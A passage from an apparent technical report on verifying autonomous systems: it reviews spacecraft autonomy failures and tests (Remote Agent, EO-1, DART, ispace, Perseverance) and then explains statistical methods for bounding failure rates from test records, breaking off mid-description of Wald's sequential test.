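SPIN had found an error of exactly this form in 1997. The developers had since made the same mistake in another part of the executive, and nobody had run a model checker on that part. After the flight, an Ames group found the fault in a weekend without knowing beforehand where it was, partly because some members recognised the pattern.

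The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of earlier opportunities on the ground or in more than 300 hours of system testing. Testing can miss such a fault because the timing that triggers it is rare. For example, if the gap between the check and the sleep lasts 10 microseconds, and one message arrives at a random moment each second, the chance of it falling in the gap is 1 in 100,000. Testers can vary the mission's goals and faults, but they do not normally control the order in which a computer switches between tasks. That order depends on what else the computer is doing, so the odds in flight may differ from those on the ground.

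The flight is strong evidence that model checking finds rare timing faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that a programme could check all its autonomous software this way, since checking a small part of one component took one person three months. The deadlock was also unrelated to the quality of Remote Agent's decisions. Its plan to stop the engine was right, so a tester who judged only its plans would have missed the deadlock.

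Engineers soon had a fix, but the team chose not to send it because they had not tested it enough. Remote Agent ran again on Friday with the known bug and a backup procedure, and met its remaining objectives. In the preceding months, a review board had likewise rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the software, including six of the last ten, because each would have altered a system that had already passed its tests.

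### Layered checks on Earth Observing-1

NASA took fewer risks with the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which began running on the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2003, after the satellite had completed its main mission. The software looked for events such as floods and volcanic eruptions in the satellite's images and scheduled more pictures of them.

The design relied on several layers, each checking the commands from the one above. For example, the satellite's Hyperion camera could overheat if left on for more than 19 minutes. Ground staff checked that every command to turn it on was followed in time by one to turn it off. The planner scheduled the two commands together, the execution software timed the camera and could turn it off, and the satellite's original fault protection could shut it down if the other layers failed.

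These layers were less independent than they appear. To keep them consistent, engineers generated some of the execution software's checks automatically from the planner's model, so a mistake in the model would carry over to the checks. In an example from the paper by Cichy and colleagues, the text requires the camera's cover to be open for a calibration, but the planner's rule requires it to be closed, and the generated check repeats the rule. The mismatch may be only a slip in the description, but if the rule was wrong, the generated check could not have caught the error.

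The team had one independent check during testing, a safety monitor built without the planner's model that read the actual commands and looked for broken limits. Even with only two values for each condition, there were more than 68 billion possible cases, each lasting a few hours, so the team varied conditions around a typical week of operations. It also required each version of the software to run without a failure for at least a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on small computers with the flight operating system, and a week on the flight testbeds.

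The team then activated the software in orbit over about a year:

| Date | What the software did in orbit |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Detected clouds in images |
| May 2003 | Showed that its commands could reach the flight software |
| July 2003 | Carried out commands that the planner had generated on the ground |
| October 2003 | Commanded a calibration image and its transmission to Earth |
| January 2004 | Made its first science observation |
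| April 2004 | Analysed an image and scheduled another in response |

The July step was particularly useful, because engineers could read the planner's commands before the satellite carried them out.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes four problems found in flight. One occurred in July 2004, when the software did not turn on a radio transmitter because a rule required the transmitter's voltage to be correct first, and the voltage could only be correct once the transmitter was on. The rule had passed every test because the ground testbed had no transmitter and its simulator always reported the voltage of one that was already running.

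In January 2005, operators turned the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model did not allow a command to turn on equipment that was already on, so the planner cancelled the next contact. The operators then turned the transmitter off, which removed the conflict, but the planner did not restore the contact. The test team had treated the people on the ground as a source of goals and had not allowed for them changing the satellite's state without going through the planner.

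Neither problem endangered the satellite. The layers worked as intended, but each was designed to prevent an action, so they could protect the satellite and still make it miss a contact. That is a good trade-off in orbit, where another contact is a few hours away.

### The DART collision

A spacecraft closing on another must act without delay. NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft had to approach an old military communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre near it. Its designers gave it no means of receiving commands because they thought this suited a test of autonomy. It launched on 15 April 2005 and hit the satellite less than 11 hours later.

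NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the accident to the navigation software, which compared its estimate of DART's position and speed with sensor readings. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was always wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, which would put the position out by 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. The software restarted about every three minutes for the rest of the mission, and each time it took in the wrong speed again.

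Navigation software can often recover from an error like this. In simplified form, it updates its estimate like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The *gain*, *K*, sets how much weight the software gives each measurement. If the software updates its position estimate once a second and never corrects its speed estimate, a speed error of 0.6 metres a second leaves the position wrong by 0.6 × (1 − K)/K metres. That is about 11 metres with a gain of 0.05, and 59 metres with a gain of 0.01. DART's engineers had lowered the gain late in development and, under pressure to keep the launch date, did not test the change properly. Investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle. The Remote Agent team had refused late changes to avoid this kind of mistake.

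DART was supposed to begin measuring its distance to the satellite accurately when it flew through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind it. The sphere had a radius of only 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than two metres. After that, a sensor gave DART an increasingly accurate direction to the satellite but no reliable distance, so it steered straight at the satellite. A collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data. At impact, those data showed DART 130 metres from the satellite and moving away, when it was approaching at 1.5 metres a second.

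Ground staff had noticed the navigation errors and the high fuel use but could not intervene. The board's chairman told reporters there was "not one single cause", according to SpaceNews, and removing any of the main faults would have prevented the accident.

Conventional testing against requirements would have missed at least one of these faults. The receiver easily met its requirement, which allowed its speed readings to be wrong by up to 2 metres a second, but the navigation software could not cope with an error even a third that size. The simulator could not reveal this because it modelled the receiver's speed readings as perfect. Most of the team did not know that the software used those readings, so nobody had a reason to model their errors. The team's fault analysis had also concentrated on sensors that stopped working, and paid too little attention to sensors that kept running but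 gave inaccurate readings.

DART was closer to an automatic system than an autonomous one, by the definition used for the aircraft at Edwards. NASA describes its software as mostly a timed sequence of fixed commands, adapted from a launch rocket, that could not adjust to unexpected inputs. Once the navigation data were wrong, the fixed rules made DART fly at the satellite without information on how far away it was, a response nobody had chosen. Software can therefore produce unanticipated outcomes even if it cannot plan. The investigators recommended that future craft of this kind use collision sensors completely independent of their main navigation.

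### A correct reading at a crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because the software rejected a correct altitude measurement. The lander was heading for a site inside a crater, which Moon Monday identifies as Atlas. As it crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres, so the altitude reading rose sharply.

Engineers had programmed the software to reject any altitude reading that differed too much from its own estimate, to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. The software treated the jump at the rim as a fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. According to ispace (2023), the lander slowed to less than a metre a second as planned, but it was still about five kilometres above the surface when its estimated altitude reached zero. It continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and a fall from that height on the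 Moon ends at more than 120 metres a second.

The simulated landings had not properly covered this terrain, partly because the company moved the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. The filter was probably a sensible design for flatter ground, but a reading that would have been rare there was certain to occur at the new site.

A test that fed false altitudes to the software over flat ground would have made the filter look good. To find its flaw, testers also had to give it a working altimeter and a real cliff, because a sensor fault and a cliff produce the same sudden jump in the reading. The software could tell them apart by waiting, since a brief fault disappears while the reading beyond a cliff stays consistent with the lander's descent. But a sensor that consistently read three kilometres too high would pass this check, so the designer would also need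 a terrain map or a second sensor. Consulting either one takes time, which is limited during descent.

ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025. This time the company traced the loss to the laser rangefinder, which did not provide valid readings early enough. Loosening the filter would have helped the first lander but not the second, and a test programme has to cover good data that look wrong as well as data that are missing or late.

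### Driving and scheduling on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover has the longest record of autonomy on another planet. According to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, its self-driving software uses camera images to find hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead and plans a way round them. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by its 1,312th *sol*, or Martian day. The figure for the earlier Curiosity rover was 6.2%.

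This measures how much the operators use the software, not its failure rate. They can still plan a drive by hand where the ground looks difficult. Unlike a lander, a rover can also stop and wait for help. At its top speed of about four centimetres a second, Perseverance takes six minutes to cover the 15 metres ahead of it.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that a generative AI model had chosen on Earth (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*). Engineers first checked the commands on a detailed simulation of the rover, examining more than half a million variables (Mars Daily, *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*). In one respect, the AI's plan was easier to test than the rover's own driving software, because the model chose the route before the drive and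 engineers could examine that route instead of a sample of routes the software might choose.

#### The onboard planner

Perseverance also schedules many of its own activities. Operators used to give each one a fixed time, with a large margin in case it ran late or a motor took longer to warm up. An onboard planner now reschedules activities as conditions change and puts the rover to sleep to save energy.

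Its designers avoided one of Remote Agent's problems by making the planner simpler. Remote Agent's planner could go back and reconsider earlier placements, and it sometimes ran out of time doing so. This planner places activities one at a time and never revisits earlier placements. It may therefore miss a better schedule, but its designers could prove that it always finishes and could calculate how its running time grows with the number of activities.

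The main test campaign began in October 2021, several months after the rover reached Mars, so testers could turn real plans into test scenarios. The planner revises its schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity departs from the plan, so the team could not test every possible sequence. It mainly tested individual functions and used complete scenarios as a second check. In November 2022, the planner managed a self-driving run for the first time, on a high-fidelity test rover on Earth.

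*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes the planner's activation on Mars as "crawl, walk, run". Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled Perseverance three times. The first trial lasted about half an hour and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and contact with Earth, and the third was a full Martian day of real work. After a two-week rehearsal with the test rover in August, regular use began on 5 October. At first, the planner could change the times of activities but not their order. Later, operators let it reorder them and add optional ones if there was enough energy. They never switched on some of its functions, because the benefit did not justify the testing they would have needed.

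Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, including 17.4 kilometres of driving. In a sample of more than 300 sols, it completed 96% of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities. Before deployment, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* had forecast energy savings of up to 20% and said that some science campaigns would take 25% fewer days. Chien gives no comparable figures, so it is hard to say whether the planner met those forecasts.

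Operators filed 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system between October 2023 and early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Waldram attributes only one of the 25 and half of another to the planner's flight software, and none forced the team to return to the old method. Waldram and Chien both work at JPL, which built the system, but two years of daily use is much better evidence than a short demonstration.

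The planner saved so much energy that the battery often approached its upper limit. To avoid overcharging it, the planner kept the rover's computer awake, which drained the battery further than the older method of releasing surplus power as heat did. This broke no limit and harmed no equipment, but it wasted some of the energy the planner was meant to save. Operators are responding by improving their power predictions and adding more optional work.

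### Learned controllers and groups of satellites

Engineers have recently begun to test neural networks that steer spacecraft. In May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used software trained by reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The station is the nearest thing to a live range in space. It provides real weightlessness, and an astronaut can catch the robot if it goes the wrong way. Unlike open space, though, the station has air and walls, and a robot that drifts into a wall at walking pace does little damage.

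In October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany turned their small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation using a controller they had trained in simulation and then sent to the satellite. Turning is a good first task for a learned controller because if the satellite ends up pointing the wrong way, its ordinary software can usually take over and correct it. This is good evidence that training in simulation can transfer to a real satellite, but a few turns cannot show how the controller would respond to a failing wheel or a sensor blinded by the Sun.

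Mistakes are harder to undo when a neural network determines how a spacecraft fires its engines. Advanced Space, an American company, has tested a network that designed a manoeuvre on board a spacecraft, with a separate safety check to validate the result. The first attempt failed because of an incorrect file path, and the second worked. The company presents the first attempt as proof that the system fails gracefully. That is fair for a file error, but an incorrect manoeuvre that looked plausible would be a much harder test of the safety check.

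Europe has longer experience with more conventional autonomy. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched its first Proba satellite in 2001 to demonstrate onboard autonomy, and Tran and colleagues note that the satellite relied less on software models of itself than the American experiment did. In March 2025, ESA's two Proba-3 spacecraft flew about 150 metres apart for several hours, holding their positions to within a millimetre without control from the ground. This was a severe test of sensors and thrusters, but the spacecraft had a fixed formation to keep, so they faced few choices like those the aircraft at Edwards had to make.

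Satellites that share detections come closer to the Edwards mission. One might detect smoke and prompt another to turn and look, and the second would have to give up a planned picture. JPL's FAME demonstration is designed to test this kind of cooperation with up to 50 craft and instruments over three years. Chien dates its first flights to autumn 2024. In July 2025, JPL tested a simpler version on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite built by the British company Open Cosmos. The satellite looked about 500 kilometres ahead, and its software had roughly a minute to detect clouds and decide whether to take a picture.

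Groups of satellites also change after testing ends, and each new arrival changes the conditions in which the older satellites make decisions. Woodard, Adams and colleagues at NASA have proposed a standard that would let spacecraft from different organisations and generations work together. A common message format would help, but a team that launches a satellite in 2026 cannot test it with one that will be designed in 2030. If the team keeps a working copy on the ground, later teams can test their own satellites against it. Otherwise, the first full test of the two together will take place in orbit.

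## What a record of tests can show

A spacecraft team may get only one attempt, but a team with two small aircraft can fly the same kind of mission hundreds of times and count the failures. Suppose the aircraft complete 300 missions without breaking the separation limit. This record supports a conclusion about future missions, but a weaker one than it seems to. The conclusion also depends on the missions being *independent*, meaning that a result on one does not make the same result more likely on the next, and *representative*, meaning that each condition came up about as often in testing as it will in service.

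### The zero-failure bound

If the chance of failure on one mission is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3.0, or

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean missions, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

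As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the 95% attached to this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. To get that probability, the team would also need an opinion about the rate before the test, which the calculation does not use.

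Most of the flight programmes in this field have far fewer than 300 runs. The Guardrails monitor on the X-62A passed all 14 of its test scenarios. If those scenarios had been a random sample, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 19%. But engineers chose each one to test a particular limit, so that bound does not apply to the monitor's failure rate in service.

A single failure raises the limit by more than half, to about 4.74/n, the rate at which the chance of one failure or none is 5%.

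| Failures seen | Upper limit after 300 missions | Missions needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 474 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |

Planning 300 missions and extending the test to 474 if one fails gives the aircraft two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of completing 300 missions without a failure is 4.9%, and the chance of one failure in the first 300 followed by 174 successes is another 2.6%. The total is 7.5%, so the team can no longer claim 95% confidence. It can avoid the problem by deciding before the first flight when it will stop and adjusting the limits to match.

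### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

The rule of 3/n is practical for modest targets but hopeless for extreme ones. Civil aviation authorities want catastrophic failures in airliners to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is reasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To demonstrate by testing that an aircraft meets the target, a team would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

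Butler and Finelli made the same case in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

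Butler and Finelli also considered whether faster testing could help. A flight-control program takes in new data ten or more times a second, so every hour of flight contains at least 36,000 chances to go wrong. A program that took one input a month, and that testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because such a program would not control anything in real time. The case is more relevant to the two aircraft than Butler and Finelli allowed, because the decision to join the other aircraft comes up perhaps once a mission and a simulator can repeat it millions of times. The result would then be a limit on failures in the simulated world, which includes whatever its builders got wrong.

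Another approach would be to have separate teams write two versions of the software and accept a command only when both versions agree. As with an autonomous system and its monitor, multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and experiments found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even when the teams share nothing. Some situations are harder than others, so if one version fails, the situation was probably hard, and the other version is more likely to fail too.

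The argument in both papers is mostly arithmetic, and faster computers have not weakened it for live testing. Cars face the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that it would take about 844 million failure-free miles to show that a car's failure rate is half the human rate, with a safety factor of two. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

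Many autonomous systems do not need to be that reliable. A small aircraft like the Lynx can fail once in a thousand flights over a closed range without hurting anyone. Where a failure would do more harm, designers can add separate protection so that no single program has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The stations relied on separate protection to provide the remaining reliability they needed. A runtime monitor serves the same purpose. A team can test a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

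### Adding evidence from before the test

A team usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as proofs about part of the software, results from an earlier version or a long record with a similar aircraft. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results. Before the test, the assessor expresses their opinion of the failure rate as a set of probabilities, called the *prior*, and then uses the results to update it.

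Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show how little a clean record adds when the assessor has no earlier evidence. If software has run for *t* hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. If the assessor needs an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior.

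Few assessors can justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only what they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", an example from Zhao and colleagues. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

When there are no failures, it is easy to work out which prior this is. Suppose the assessor starts with confidence *θ* that the failure rate is at most *ε*, and wants to show that it is at most *b*, a less demanding limit. The most sceptical prior puts all of *θ* exactly at *ε*, where good software is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above *b*, where unacceptable software is most likely to produce one. After *n* clean missions, the confidence is

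θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With *ε* at one in 10,000 and *b* at one in 1,000, the number of clean missions needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on the starting point:

| Confidence before the test | Clean missions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports similar reductions in testing for cars and concludes that strong prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible. The table also shows the danger of relying on prior confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs more missions than the 3,000 of the zero-failure bound, while one who starts at 95% needs none. The method uses the stated prior conservatively but provides no check on whether that prior was justified.

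Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process could justify much confidence. If a company's method has succeeded on all eight of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, they put the chance of success on the ninth at (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That assumes the ninth project is like the others, which is doubtful for a machine that makes decisions no earlier product made. Conservative Bayesian methods therefore work well for targets of one in a thousand or one in 10,000. For a target of one in a billion, almost all the confidence still has to come from sources other than testing.

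#### How a failure affects the conservative calculation

The most sceptical prior changes after a failure. If the assessor has allowed for the possibility that good software never fails, this prior can put all of *θ* on a failure rate of zero. A single failure then rules out that rate, and confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to argue that even good software has some tiny minimum failure rate.

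*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the type of failure matters too. Its example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can intervene when there is no danger or fail to intervene when there is. The assessor starts out 90% confident that fewer than about one decision in nine billion is wrong. The monitor then makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one mistake. An assessor who takes the two types of mistake into account needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to recover 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who only counts mistakes would need.

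If the assessor can defend a minimum rate only for mistakes in general, not for each type, no number of correct decisions is enough. Good software might then be almost incapable of this particular mistake, so making it even once is strong evidence that the software is not good. Salako and Muhammad's figures are illustrative, and no test range will log ten trillion decisions, but the type of mistake matters in much smaller records too. If the log entry is only "monitor error", the assessor can become overconfident, so testers should record whether the monitor took over needlessly or failed to take over.

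### Behaviour that has not appeared yet

The calculations so far count failures, so someone must define failure beforehand. A test team also wants to know how likely the aircraft are to do something they have never done before, whether good or bad. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a problem of this kind while breaking German Enigma ciphers. Linguists later used their method to estimate how many words of a language are missing from a sample of text.

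The *Good-Turing estimate* is very simple:

chance that the next run shows something new ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose a team flies the two-aircraft mission 400 times and sorts the runs by what the joining aircraft did. Most runs fall into a few common groups, such as "joined from the south" or "circled wide and waited". Twelve runs each show a behaviour seen in no other run. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new behaviour is therefore 12/400, or 3%.

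This works because, if the order of the runs makes no difference, any of the 400 could equally well have been flown last. A run flown last would have surprised the team only if none of the other 399 had shown the same behaviour, which is true of exactly 12 runs. So 12 in 400, or 3%, is a fair estimate of how often a new run brings a surprise. If another five behaviours appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the 95% range around this estimate at roughly 1% to 5%.

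The 3% chance applies to each mission, so the chance that at least one of the next 100 missions shows a behaviour missing from the test record is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A team with these results should expect surprises in service and plan for them.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software security, where testers feed a program millions of random inputs to find weaknesses. In one campaign, the chance that the next input would trigger new behaviour was about 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. Testers can use this trend to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. The two-aircraft team could do the same by recalculating the estimate after every hundred flights. If it stays at 3%, the aircraft still have many behaviours that the tests have not revealed.

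The answer depends on how the team sorts the runs. If it records only whether the second aircraft joined, turned back or got lost, there may be no behaviour that appeared exactly once, and the estimate is then zero. If it treats every slightly different track as a new behaviour, all 400 runs are unique and the estimate is 100%. Both figures are valid but not useful. Before looking at the flights, the team should choose groups that would lead to different decisions about the aircraft.

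The estimate also does not measure harm, and most new behaviours may be harmless, such as an unusual but safe approach. *STADS* uses the figure as a ceiling on the risk of finding a weakness, since new behaviour that reveals a weakness cannot be more likely than new behaviour in general. This ceiling is less reliable for aircraft, because a harmful run can be placed in a familiar group. If both aircraft follow the vehicle and neglect their search, the team may file the run under "joined and tracked", a group with hundreds of members, and the estimate will not count the harm.

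### Tests that are not a fair sample

Both 3/n and the Good-Turing estimate require test runs that resemble service. A search program such as RAPT chooses scenarios that don't resemble service, so if the aircraft fails in half of them, we learn almost nothing about how often it will fail in service.

A team can sometimes correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose it flies 100 missions in strong wind, of which ten fail, and 100 in lighter wind, of which one fails. The raw failure rate is 5.5%. If strong wind occurs on only 2% of real missions, the weighted rate is

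0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2%

This works when the team knows how often each condition occurs and has sampled everything else fairly within each group. A search that picks each scenario based on earlier results does not sample fairly. Any fault it finds is still real, at least in the simulator, however unusual the conditions. It therefore makes more sense to use the search to find faults and to estimate the failure rate from a separate set of randomly drawn runs.

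Test missions can be less independent than they seem. If all 300 missions take place in one calm week, the team has sampled only one week's weather. Salako and Muhammad modelled software whose chance of failing depends on what happened on the previous run. When the assessor had any doubt that the runs were independent, confidence rose with the first clean runs, levelled off and eventually fell towards zero. It fell because a very long clean record may mean either that the software is good or that conditions have stayed easy, and on the most sceptical reading the second explanation becomes more likely as the record grows.

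#### Opponents who learn

The same problem arises when people take part in the test. Suppose ten drivers each try to escape the two aircraft 30 times, and nobody succeeds. The team has 300 clean runs, but runs with the same driver resemble each other. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent runs that such a sample is worth:

effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of runs per driver and *ρ* is how strongly one driver's results are correlated, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 300 runs give as much information as 77 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. The team cannot calculate *ρ* from a record with no escapes, so it would have to estimate it from something that varies, such as how long the aircraft lost sight of the vehicle on each run.

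The sample for estimating how likely a new driver is to find a way to escape is just ten drivers, which puts the upper limit on that probability at 26%. Lowering this limit requires more drivers rather than more runs with the same ten.

Drivers also improve with practice. The team can look at the runs in order and check whether the vehicle gets closer to escaping as the drivers gain experience. If it does, the average over all 300 runs makes the next run look safer than it is. An enemy with months to study the aircraft would differ even more from these drivers, and no statistical correction covers a tactic that nobody in the test tried. The team can still report a failure rate for the opponents it used and describe what they knew.

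### Software that changes between runs

The zero-failure bound applies to one version of the software. Engineers kept changing the X-62A's software during its dogfight tests, so strictly speaking the count of tests restarted many times. A developer will object that most changes are improvements and that discarding the earlier results is wasteful.

*Reliability-growth curves* are the usual compromise. Engineers record each failure, fix the cause and continue testing. If the fixes work, the gaps between failures get longer, and engineers can fit a curve to them to estimate the current failure rate. The Department of Defense recommends the same approach for autonomy, with separate curves for major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. Managers can then see whether a system is on course to meet its target by a given date.

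Littlewood and Strigini give the results for a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total testing time grew almost 12-fold but reliability improved only 3.6-fold, because faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

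A common curve assumes that the number of failures grows as a power of the testing time *t*:

failures so far = a × tᵇ

When *b* is less than 1, failures are becoming less frequent. Fitting the curve to the two points above gives *b* = 0.48 and an average of about 1,190 units to the next failure, compared with 1,054 from the model that Littlewood and Strigini used. The difference is small here but becomes large when engineers extend the curve well beyond the data. On this curve, reaching an average of 10,000 units would take about 60 times as much testing as the programme had already done.

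Butler and Finelli extended a similar curve much further. One program in an experiment failed on 98% of inputs before its first fixes and on fewer than one in 1,000 by the sixth bug. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for an airliner, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even for a slow system that testers could run at 1,000 times its normal speed, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years in the six programs they examined.

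These curves also assume that fixes do not make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and most models either ignore bad fixes or average out their effects. A change to the route planner might remove a near miss that happened once in 50 missions and introduce a fault that sends both aircraft off the range. The curve would keep rising until the new fault appeared.

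The Department of Defense adds that most of the models do not account for changes in the environment. This is a serious weakness for a build-up test programme, because testers make the scenarios harder as the system improves, and the failure rate may stay level for months while the software gets much better. A team can instead keep a fixed set of scenarios, fly it with every version and plot only those results. The resulting curve is a good guide for managing development. The team should also restart the zero-failure count for the version it intends to field, so that the evidence about that version comes from its own failure-free runs.

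### Missions that the monitor cuts short

A takeover hides what the autonomy would have done next, but the team can still put limits on its failure rate. Suppose the monitor intervened on 6 of 300 missions and the aircraft kept their distance on all of them. The record answers three questions differently:

- For the autonomy and monitor together, there were 300 clean missions, so the upper limit on separation breaches is 1%.
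- For the autonomy alone, there were somewhere between zero and six failures. The upper limit is 1% if it would have turned away every time and 3.9% if it never would have.
- For the monitor alone, there were six tests, and it passed them all. The upper limit on its failure rate is 39%.

To show that a monitor fails no more than once in 1,000 times, a team needs about 3,000 occasions on which the monitor has to act, and good autonomy software produces very few. Testers can create more by replacing the autonomy with a program written to head for the limits, as teams have done in flights at Aberdeen and Eglin. They still have to vary the approaches to the limits enough to represent the ways real software would go wrong.

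To narrow the range for the autonomy, the team has to judge each takeover individually. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake. Replaying the moment in simulation can help, but the simulator has to predict how other people would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume these judgements are correct. If the analysts cannot agree on two of the six cases, the team can count both as failures and report the higher limit.

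### Conditions that change after fielding

A test record describes the conditions at the time of the test. Suppose 60 of the 300 clean missions took place in strong wind and 240 in lighter wind, which matches the weather at the first base. The aircraft then move to a base where the wind is strong on 60% of days. In the worst case that fits the record, all the risk is in strong wind, where 60 clean missions allow a failure rate of up to 5%. The overall failure rate could then be 20% × 5%, or 1%, at the first base, which is the ordinary bound, and 60% × 5%, or 3%, at the new one. The bound is three times as high at the new base, even though the aircraft and the record are the same.

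The team could make this correction only because it had logged the wind. *CUBICS* (2026) builds the idea into a method for assessing machine-learning components, with a separate failure probability for each type of situation instead of a single overall rate. Each type therefore needs enough runs of its own. If 300 missions are split evenly among 20 types, each type gets only 15, and the upper limit on its failure probability is about 18%.

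It is harder to know what to do when the team has not measured the change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because weather and traffic data show fewer difficult situations in summer. On that basis, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 clean summer ones.

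That value is much lower than most engineers would expect, given that the car was the same and the new conditions were probably easier. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the comparison between the seasons is right. The exact value depends on the assessor's starting opinions, but the result is a useful warning against giving a test record full weight under new conditions. It does not help a team moving from easy conditions to hard ones.

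### What kind of decision the statistics can support

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, has published two views of testing that seem to conflict. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, argues that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests "cannot possibly" cover every decision context an autonomous system could face. The system must be dependable in situations very different from those tested, and some systems will keep changing their own logic after fielding. Tate concludes that developers and commanders need a different source of assurance.

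Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020) are more hopeful about what tests can do. In *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, they recommend sequential testing, in which the team checks results as they arrive and stops when it has enough evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the method in 1943, after a US Navy captain asked for a rule for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. Wojton and colleagues found that defence testers use it too little, and they single out autonomous systems as a promising use.

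Wald's test compares two possible failure rates. Suppose the team would be happy with 1%, would reject 5% and will accept a 5% risk of either mistake. It keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at zero. Each successful mission subtracts 0.041, the logarithm of 0.99/0.95, because success is slightly more likely if the rate is 1%.
2. Each failure adds 1.61, the logarithm of 5, because failure is five times as likely if the rate is 5%.
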